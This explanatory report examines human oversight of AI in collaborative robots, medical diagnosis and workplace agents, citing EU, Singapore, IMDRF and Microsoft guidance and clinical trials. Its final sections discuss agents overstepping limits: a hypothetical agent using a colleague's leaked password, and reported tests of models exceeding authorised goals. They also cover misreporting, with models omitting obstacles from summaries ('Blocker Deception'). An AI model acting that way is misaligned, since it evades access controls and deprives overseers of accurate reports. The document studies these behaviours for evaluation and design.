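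The last of these requirements can conflict with human oversight. An employer might ask a worker to watch a robot for a whole shift and stop it if anything looks wrong. This would resemble the human-on-the-loop arrangement in the European checklist, but it is also the kind of monitoring that the Machinery Regulation requires designers to avoid. A better design would limit the robot's force automatically and involve the worker only when a decision is needed.

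The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a different list, so these requirements will instead reach manufacturers through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules that reflect the Act's, including those on human oversight, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers that follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

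Supporters can point out that robot makers will have one main set of technical rules to follow, a simplification that EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes. Critics worry about the wait for detailed AI requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls it a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. The general machinery requirements will still apply from January 2027, so robots will not be unregulated, but the Machinery Regulation may lack the detailed AI requirements for up to 18 months because the Commission has yet to write them.

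The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for convenience or for aspects of performance that do not affect safety, unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that shortens a robot's path to save time should still count as a safety component if a bad path could bring the arm to a worker's face.

### Stress and predictable movement

A robot can stay within every force limit and still be unpleasant to work beside. If it brushes a worker's hand twenty times a shift, just below the pain threshold, each contact may be within the limits, but the worker may still watch the arm all day, work more slowly and go home tense.

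Research reviewed in *Trust by Design* (Merchán-Cruz, Gabelaia and colleagues, 2025) links cobots to stress, job insecurity and uncertainty about one's role when companies introduce them badly. Only some of these problems stem from how the robot moves, and a slower arm won't reassure a worker who fears being replaced. The manufacturer can do little about that fear, but the employer can do more, through training and honest information about jobs.

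Much of the evidence for collaboration measures output. Zanella and colleagues cite studies in which work shared with robots took up to 50% less time per cycle than work by people alone. Idle time was 85% lower when people worked with robots that took account of human movements than in all-human teams. Less idle time can mean that the person and robot are well coordinated, but it can also mean that the worker gets fewer short breaks or is struggling to keep up.

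The Machinery Regulation's section on ergonomics sets no maximum stress level comparable to the 140-newton limit for a hand. Setting one would be difficult because people differ and a new robot may be stressful for a week and then become routine. A factory could still compare workers' errors and anonymous survey answers before and after it installs a robot, and measure how far workers choose to stay from the arm. It should repeat these measurements after several months, since the strain of a machine-set pace may take longer to appear than the fear of being hit.

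The 2019 guidelines already cover psychological harm, because they protect mental integrity. Machinery law requires engineers to reduce that harm through the machine's design, including its pace and controls.

### When the robot learns

Force limits are valuable for robots that learn because they apply no matter why the robot moves. Engineers can place a "safety filter" between the learned program and the motors. The filter changes commands only when they would break a limit, and then as little as possible. Zanella and colleagues also describe work in which a robot controller learned its task by trial and error while keeping its energy below a set threshold.

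The filter still needs the right speed limit. A robot that passes gears to a worker might learn that a higher path saves half a second, but that path crosses the space where the worker's face is when they lean forward. The limit should now be 0.13 metres per second, but the filter still applies the 1.35 that was correct for a hand. This can happen without any malfunction, because the engineers' measurements were accurate for the robot's original path. A path closer to a metal fixture could create a similar problem if the robot can now trap a hand there.

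One solution is to assume the worst case at all times, which Zanella and colleagues calculate would limit a small research robot to about 0.10 metres per second everywhere. Another is to track the worker's body with cameras and adjust the speed limit continuously. This could let the robot move more than ten times faster when it is near less sensitive areas and clamping is impossible. But the worker's safety would then depend on the tracking system, which might misclassify a bent head as a shoulder. Most factories do not use such systems, partly because the technology is not reliable enough and partly because smaller companies prefer simpler equipment.

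A third option is to let the robot learn only within a space and range of movements that engineers have tested. For example, it could learn a better order for handing over parts, but it could not raise its arm above the worker's chest. The European aviation regulator similarly limits its imaginary co-pilot to a fixed list of tasks.

Force limits are also a poor guide to safety during long contact. When a worker and a robot carry a heavy panel together, hours of strain on the worker's shoulders are a greater danger than a sudden blow. Zanella and colleagues find that current standards do little to address this strain. The gap matters more if the robot learns from its partner. A robot rewarded for speed might learn that a worker walks faster when pulled a little harder, and increase the pull over several weeks without reaching a force limit.

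The worker adapts as well. After a month beside the gear-handling robot, they may know its rhythm so well that they reach into the box just as the arm withdraws. If the robot then learns a better sequence, the same habit puts the worker's hand in its way. The force limit should keep the collision from causing injury, but the worker can no longer rely on the predictability that made the habit safe. When a learned sequence changes, the worker should therefore get a warning and the first few cycles should run more slowly, even if the new movements are harmless in theory.

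The law may not require a new safety assessment after such changes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a "substantial modification" as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer who sells a robot that learns has planned for it to change. Not requiring a new assessment makes sense if the original one covered everything the robot could learn, but it leaves a gap if the manufacturer tested only the robot's behaviour on the day of sale.

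### The "Trust by Design" proposal

Merchán-Cruz and colleagues offer a broader framework for what the European Commission calls Industry 5.0, meaning industry that is human-centred, sustainable and resilient. They searched two databases, found 9,211 records, read 389 articles in full and kept 93. They then added standards and policy documents, and illustrated the framework with scenarios from industry.

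Its seven principles are human agency, transparency, privacy, fairness, safety and reliability, accountability, and user involvement and training. The first six closely follow the European requirements. The seventh gives more prominence to consulting users, which the 2019 guidelines place under diversity and fairness. The list omits environmental well-being, although sustainability is an aim of Industry 5.0.

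The framework is most useful where it adapts these principles to physical work. Transparency includes showing what a robot is about to do, through signals or predictable movements. A worker at a bench needs to know where the arm will be in the next second far more than why a neural network chose that path. Safety includes psychological safety, so a robot might adapt to the worker's pace instead of the worker having to keep up with it. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues also recommend "failure-mode drills", which deliberately expose users to AI errors so they can practise correcting them. For instance, a robot could hand over a wrong gear once a week to see whether the worker notices. This would test automation bias under more normal conditions than an announced examination.

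The proposed measurements are less convincing. They include trust surveys and the rate at which people override the system. A falling override rate could mean that the robot has improved, or that workers have stopped checking it. The surveys have a similar weakness because they measure workers' trust, not the robot's trustworthiness. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues know that people can trust a machine too much, and they aim for "justified confidence rather than blind faith". Yet they treat any discomfort in user tests as a warning sign to address. If a robot sometimes stops late, workers are right to be nervous, and the engineers should fix the brakes before trying to improve the survey results.

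Accountability also needs more work. The framework suggests that someone should always be responsible for monitoring the system's output, such as a shift supervisor who reviews every critical suggestion. That could work for a program that plans next week's shifts, but no supervisor can review every movement of a robot arm. If the arm hurts someone, the supervisor could still be blamed for a speed limit that an engineer set months earlier. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues recognise that workers may avoid a system if they fear becoming scapegoats, and recommend keeping logs of the robot's actions and of human overrides. For a robot that learns, the log would also have to record when its movements changed, who approved the change and whether anyone measured the forces again.

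## Medical AI: reliability of the doctor and the system together

A limit on a robot's force protects a factory worker even if the two coordinate badly, but diagnosis has no such safeguard. An AI system's advice usually reaches the patient through a doctor, who may accept it, improve it or replace it with something worse. Medical device regulators have therefore begun to ask how well the doctor and the system perform together.

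### The regulators' principle

*Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, sets out ten principles for devices that use machine learning. The seventh is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team. The same regulators built on this principle in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024).

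In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from different countries coordinate their rules, issued an international version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. It recommends that developers assess a device in the clinical setting where people will use it, "rather than just the device in isolation". They should consider users' skills, how well users understand the output and its limits, and the potential for overreliance. Under another principle, formal testing should also cover use by the human-AI team.

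These principles are not binding. IMDRF is working them into more detailed guidance covering a product's whole life, in the draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft treats human oversight as a universal concept, according to RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*.

Engineers define reliability for stated conditions of use. The seventh principle changes its meaning by treating the doctor, formerly one of those conditions, as part of the system. A program may label 95% of stored scans correctly, but a hospital needs to know how often its patients get the right diagnosis when doctors use the program, and that rate can be higher or lower than 95%.

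### How to calculate team accuracy

Let a be the probability that the AI is right. The doctor sees its answer and then gives the final one, which is right with probability r when the AI is right and with probability w when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the team is:

team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w

With a = 0.90, r = 0.95 and w = 0.30, the result is 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885, which is below the 0.90 that the AI achieves alone. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right, but the doctor wrongly overrules it in 45 of those. The AI gets the other 100 wrong, and the doctor corrects 30 of them. Together they make 15 fewer correct diagnoses than the AI would alone.

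The doctor improves on the AI only by correcting more errors than they introduce, and this gets harder as the AI improves. A system that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. A doctor who corrects three of them can wrongly overrule at most two of the 990 correct answers and still do better than the AI alone.

The comparison with the doctor alone matters too. A doctor who is right in 80% of cases without help gains 8.5 percentage points by joining this team. The formula counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, so a hospital would want to calculate r and w separately for patients with and without the disease.

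Researchers have measured r and w directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the experimenters made 12 of the suggestions wrong, so the supposed AI was right 70% of the time. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the radiologists' results, first for that AI and then for one right 90% of the time.

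| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right (r) | Correct when the AI was wrong (w) | Team accuracy, AI right 70% of the time | Team accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 79% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the 70% AI, and the difference was small. All three groups would do worse than the 90% AI. The last column is a rough guide, because radiologists would probably follow a better system more often, which would raise r and lower w. The experiment also had no consequences for patients, and its AI made errors at a far higher rate than systems in clinical use.

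An AI system can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An experiment that tests only wrong suggestions would not reveal these errors of omission.

### When a better update lowers team accuracy

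Doctors catch more of an AI system's errors when they know where to expect them, which they learn by working with a particular version of the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of what can happen when the version changes. An AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

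Bansal and colleagues do not calculate the effect on the doctor's decisions, but the formula can illustrate it with plausible numbers. This example assumes that the doctor caught 80% of the old version's errors, which were all in younger patients, and catches only 10% of the new ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (a) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Final answer right when the AI is right (r) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
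| Final answer right when the AI is wrong (w) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| AI errors per 1,000 patients | 50 | 20 |
| Errors after the doctor's decision | 29 | 38 |
| Team accuracy | 0.971 | 0.962 |

The AI makes 30 fewer errors, but patients are worse off because the doctor still double-checks its results for younger patients, for whom it is now always right, and accepts its errors on elderly patients.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring such changes with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update adds no new errors. In the example, the old version was right for 950 patients and the new one is right for 930 of them, which gives a score of 0.98. An update can therefore score high and still be harmful if the few new errors are in cases the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility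 for an individual user, which rules out new errors only in cases where that user trusts the system. This definition suits the doctor better, but a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out when each of them trusts the system.

In an online game that tested this idea, paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they scored lower than workers who kept the old Marvin, until they learned the new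 pattern. The workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so the game isolates the effect of their expectations about Marvin. A doctor, however, might notice some of the new errors through medical knowledge.

Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples, then trained another from 5,000. The second was better overall but was right in only 40% of the cases the first had got right. Their remedy was to add a penalty during training:

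total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily, so the new model departs less from what users have learned. This can reduce accuracy, but in the tests the first gains in compatibility lowered it only slightly.

IMDRF asks developers to tell users about the scope and timing of updates, and to manage the risks of retraining. The risks it names, such as bias and changes in the data, all concern the model. A notice would help the doctor in the example if it named the patients for whom the system now makes mistakes, but not if it only said that accuracy had risen to 98%. A proper test of the update would include doctors who are used to the old version.

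### Whether people and AI do better together

The result of the first calculation is common. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

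| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
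| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. One experiment used the same procedure for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People identified 81% of birds correctly by themselves and 90% with the AI, which was more than either managed alone. They recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews by themselves and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think the results differed because people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement, though they did not test this. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

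The figures are averages of very different experiments, and the AI systems are now several years old. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave the AI the parts it was better at. Their average result was positive, but there were too few to draw a conclusion. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

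The right comparison for a hospital depends on what it could use instead of a doctor and AI together. If the law or good sense requires a doctor to decide, a team that does better than the doctor alone is a gain, but where AI may work alone, a team that does worse than the AI is harder to justify. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and met the targets agreed with the FDA without a specialist checking its results.

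### Trials with doctors

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers. The AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so the extra detections were not offset by more misses. The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, which is close to what regulators ask for in their principle. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

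Trials with language models have had more mixed results. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through six difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A stronger model would not necessarily close the gap between the physicians and the model, because those with access to GPT-4 already had better answers available than their own. This matters because newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The trial did not establish why the physicians failed to benefit.

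*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects in a randomised evaluation in the treatment of urological cancers. They can occur in the same team if the AI corrects many of the doctor's mistakes but adds some of its own.

Training may not prevent the harm. In another trial reviewed by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage. Experiments in hiring and lending have also found that overseers often follow faulty advice. Physicians seem about as likely to follow bad advice when they think it comes from a human expert as when they think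 it comes from a machine.

The size of a trial limits how well it can estimate w. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that 35 physicians per group were needed to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance. That may be enough to compare overall accuracy, but if the AI is right in nine cases out of ten, only a tenth of the answers show how doctors handle its mistakes. Planting errors, as in the trial with trained physicians, gives a much better estimate of w with the same number of doctors.

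### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

All of these trials measure doctors while the AI is available or compare them with doctors who don't have it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

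Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma |
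|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance.

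If the drop is real, it also affects how researchers should read other trials. Researchers who began a study after the AI arrived would have credited it with a gain from 22.4% to 25.3%, without noticing that the doctors had started from 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way.

The study's design can't show that AI caused the drop. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani argued that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience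 could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits.

The results contain other reasons for caution. The largest fall was at the centre that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%, and an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing else changes. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change. In reply to critics, the Polish team described its work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

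A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors after a period of working with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed them through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period, and counted the examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
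|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less actively on a day without marks, then return to old habits once the marks are removed permanently. But the Polish arrangement may be more realistic for most hospitals, which are more likely to lose access to AI for an afternoon than to stop using it.

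The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss among beginners. The experience they gained in the almost year and a half between the first and last phases might have hidden it, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Other evidence on beginners is encouraging but limited. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and concluded that training with AI improved it.

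### What a "team" result measures

Results like these concern different things, although they are easy to group under the heading of human-AI teams. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full to see what each had studied. Based on their titles and summaries, 74 had looked like direct evidence on human-AI teaming, but 36 of those turned out not to be. Twenty-seven of the 86 involved one person and one AI system, yet 14 of those described their results with terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination".

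Shi and colleagues contrast two medical studies. In one, doctors judged videos of bowel growths with and without AI. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. The first is evidence about how a doctor uses advice, but only the second can show whether colleagues share information or speak up when something seems wrong. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, but a nurse can't question a recommendation that appears only on the doctor's screen.

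The researchers chose the 86 papers for variety, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. The three coders also often disagreed at first about who was working with whom, though this disagreement suggests that many papers describe their teams poorly.

By this standard, the formula for team accuracy and most of the experiments on diagnosis concern one doctor taking advice on one case. The Swedish trial measures a whole screening service, while the Polish study measures what individual doctors do without their AI. A manufacturer that has tested single doctors for an afternoon has evidence about how they take advice, but would need further tests to support a claim about a ward or the third year of use.

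### Skill as part of reliability

A doctor's own skill helps them notice the AI's mistakes, so losing skill lowers w. If w falls from 0.30 to 0.10 in the first calculation, team accuracy drops from 0.885 to 0.865 without any change in the AI. Skill also determines how well the doctor performs when the AI is unavailable, for instance after a cyberattack.

This second effect barely changes average accuracy. Suppose the AI is available for 99% of patients, and the doctor's accuracy without it falls from 80% to 60%. Even if w stays the same, the doctor makes twice as many mistakes during an outage, 40 in every 100 patients instead of 20. Yet accuracy over all patients falls only from 88.4% to 88.2%. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would probably attribute the change to chance.

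One response is to make preserving skill a separate principle, which would count even when averages look good and would protect doctors' interest in staying good at their work. But a general duty to preserve skills would also cover skills nobody needs any more. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) point out that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people can attend to other parts. A doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps might examine the folds of the bowel more thoroughly. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

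Those abilities are best treated as part of reliability. The 2019 guidelines already require a fallback plan under technical robustness, and in many hospitals the fallback is the doctor. If the doctor can no longer do the job unaided, the system lacks a working fallback. This loss of ability matters less where another fallback exists, such as postponing a routine examination until the AI is working again. The doctor's personal interest in keeping a skill belongs under human agency instead.

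Reliability in this sense needs two figures, the team's accuracy and the doctor's accuracy without AI, each with its own minimum so that a good result on one can't make up for a poor result on the other. IMDRF's principles cover only part of this. Developers are expected to consider users' skills when assessing a device, but the principle on monitoring after release covers the model and not its users. Aviation has gone further with its objective on deskilling. For medicine, van de Sande and colleagues propose separate audits with and without AI, and regular practice with the system switched off.

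Such audits would need many cases. If a doctor finds adenomas in 25 of 100 unassisted examinations, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a drop of the size reported in Poland could easily go unnoticed in one doctor. Switching the AI off more often would give a more precise estimate, but some patients might lose the benefit of a system that works. Testing doctors on recordings of past examinations with known adenomas would avoid that problem, and the recordings could include planted AI errors to measure w, though doctors may watch more carefully in a test than in routine practice.

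## Workplace agents: limits of authority and truthful reporting

A doctor who uses a diagnostic system sees its answer before anything happens to the patient, but an AI agent in an office often acts before anyone checks its work. It logs in to accounts, changes records and sends messages, sometimes for hours, and the person who gave it the job may look only at the end.

A clerk in a company's accounts department might ask an agent at noon to match 400 invoices with purchase orders, correct the supplier records and write to suppliers about any discrepancies. The agent works until six while the clerk does other things. Its mistakes take effect at once and later steps build on them, so a wrong supplier number entered at 12:30 may have spread to thirty invoices by three. If the agent uses the clerk's login, colleagues will assume the clerk made the changes. Most of what the clerk learns about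 the agent's work will come from the agent's own summary.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites an older rule that people working with a machine need to be able to see what it is doing, anticipate its next step and redirect it. Between noon and six, the clerk can do none of these unless someone has designed the work to allow it.

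### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has adapted its guidance to this situation. Its *Model AI Governance Framework* of 2020 deals mainly with AI that makes or recommends decisions. Under it, a company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then chooses how far to involve people. A person may make every decision with the AI as adviser, supervise the AI and take over when necessary, or leave the decisions to the AI.

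On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for AI agents. The ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. IMDA had updated it by 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build or buy them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

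The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four dimensions:

- assessing and bounding the risks upfront
- making humans meaningfully accountable
- implementing technical controls and processes
- enabling end-user responsibility.

Testing, security and the organisation's legal accountability carry over from earlier guidance, but control changes more. The 2020 framework lets a company choose one degree of human involvement for a whole kind of decision. In one afternoon, however, an agent can both read an invoice, which is harmless, and change a supplier's bank details, which could cost thousands, so the degree of involvement has to depend on the action. IMDA's approach is to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before it starts, and to set checkpoints at which a person must approve the next step.

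Bounded permissions of this kind are new by the standard used here. The 2019 European guidelines call for rules on which people may see which data, but have no rule on which tools a system may use or what it may change. Such a rule might allow the clerk's agent to read all invoices and edit supplier addresses, but not to release a payment.

Transparency has a more practical meaning for workplace agents, because a clerk can hardly take responsibility for an agent without knowing which accounts it can access, which changes it can make on its own and how to undo them. An explanation of why the agent matched an invoice with an order is also useful, but it comes after the match and covers only that decision.

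The framework's new definition of accountability requires it to be meaningful. A fair test would be whether the accountable person could have prevented the error with the time and information they had. "End-user responsibility" could fail that test, because the clerk probably chose neither the agent nor its permissions, and a manager may have granted wide access to save everyone time. If the clerk then takes the blame for a payment to the wrong account, they become another of Elish's moral crumple zones. The word "enabling" suggests that IMDA wants organisations to equip their users as well as make demands of them, but organisations don't have to comply because the framework is voluntary.

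### Microsoft's draft code

IMDA addresses the organisations that use agents, while Microsoft has written rules for the behaviour of the models themselves. On 14 September 2026, it published its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation, covering the models it develops in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

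The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027, so nobody can yet say how well those models will follow it.

The ranking matters when aims conflict. Suppose the accounts agent finds that its access to the current list of approved suppliers has expired. It could use a colleague's password left in a shared document, use a copy of the list from March, or leave the affected invoices unmatched. If its training rewarded only finished jobs, it would have a reason to try the password. Under Microsoft's ranking, it should leave the invoices unmatched.

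An agent can't always tell whether a restriction is deliberate or a mistake. The access may have expired because the company wanted it to, or because IT forgot to renew it. A human clerk would ring IT and have the list back in ten minutes. An agent that abandoned its task at every locked file would be safe but nearly useless, and its users might respond by giving it access to everything. Instead, the agent could set aside the affected invoices, ask for access and continue with the others.

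Microsoft's code also makes control partly a matter of the model's own behaviour. In the 2019 guidelines, control mostly means people monitoring a system and intervening in it. The code keeps the stop button from ALTAI and adds a duty on the model to accept the stop.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If a clerk interrupts it after it has converted 90 of 150 supplier records to a new numbering system, the company has two systems and no list of which records use which. Anyone who interrupts a long task needs a record of what the agent has finished and a way to reverse the work or hand it over.

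Accountability stays with people and companies. Microsoft has a separate Responsible AI Standard for this, and in its transparency report it describes two new chapters that separate the duties of AI developers from those of deployers. The code contributes to transparency differently from an explanation of a single output. Microsoft has published the intended order of priorities, so outsiders can compare it with what the models do.

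Tests at another company suggest that models can learn to stop short of a goal. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether models exceed their authorised goal when a task is difficult or impossible. With the commercial product's safeguards switched off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Because Astra still received some flags, its perfect score on the first test does not make limits on permissions unnecessary.

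### Reporting what went wrong

An agent that stays within the rules may still not report its work honestly. In November 2026, OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

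OpenAI treats such omissions as a form of deception. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October update on two other models, lists a test called "Blocker Deception" under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. It makes little difference to the person reading the report whether the model was hiding the obstacle or merely left it out.

Suppose the accounts agent used the supplier list from March and wrote, "I matched 388 of the 400 invoices and set aside 12 for review." The report is true, and the clerk would reasonably check the 12 and trust the rest. If the agent added, "I could not open the current supplier list, so I used the one from March," the clerk would know to look for invoices from suppliers that the company had dropped or added since then, most of them probably among the 388.

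A principle of truthful reporting would require an agent's account of its work to include whatever the reader needs to judge that work. At a minimum, the agent would report any parts it did not do, checks it did not run, obstacles it met and departures from its instructions. The closest requirements in the 2019 guidelines are transparency, which covers traceable decisions and honest information about a system's limits, and accountability, which covers an organisation's ability to report on actions that led to an outcome. Neither sets a standard for the system's own summary of its work. Truthful reporting is therefore a new principle, and it matters most in long tasks, where people rely on the summary instead of watching the work.

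OpenAI's results are a good reason to assess omissions separately from technical robustness, even though an omission could be seen as a kind of inaccuracy, which robustness already covers. The GPT-6.2 models behaved better in workplace simulations, but their reporting was worse in two tests, so a company that measured only the quality of actions would have seen an improvement. Complete logs are not a substitute for truthful reports, because the log of a six-hour task may run to thousands of lines and the clerk delegated the work to save time.

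Logs do make the principle testable. An evaluator can plant obstacles, such as a missing file or a search tool that returns nothing, and use the log to confirm that the agent ran into them. The evaluator then calculates:

omission rate = reports that leave out the obstacle / runs in which the agent met it

If an agent meets a planted obstacle in 50 runs and omits it from 8 reports, its omission rate is 16%. The evaluator should also count false alarms, because an agent could get a rate of 0% by listing every possible problem in every report, including ones it never met.

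Long reports take time to read. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed a worker who had asked an AI for a summary and received "a totally new 9-page document". An agent can reasonably report first whatever could change the reader's next step and leave the rest in the log. It would mention the March supplier list, but not that a web page loaded on the second attempt.

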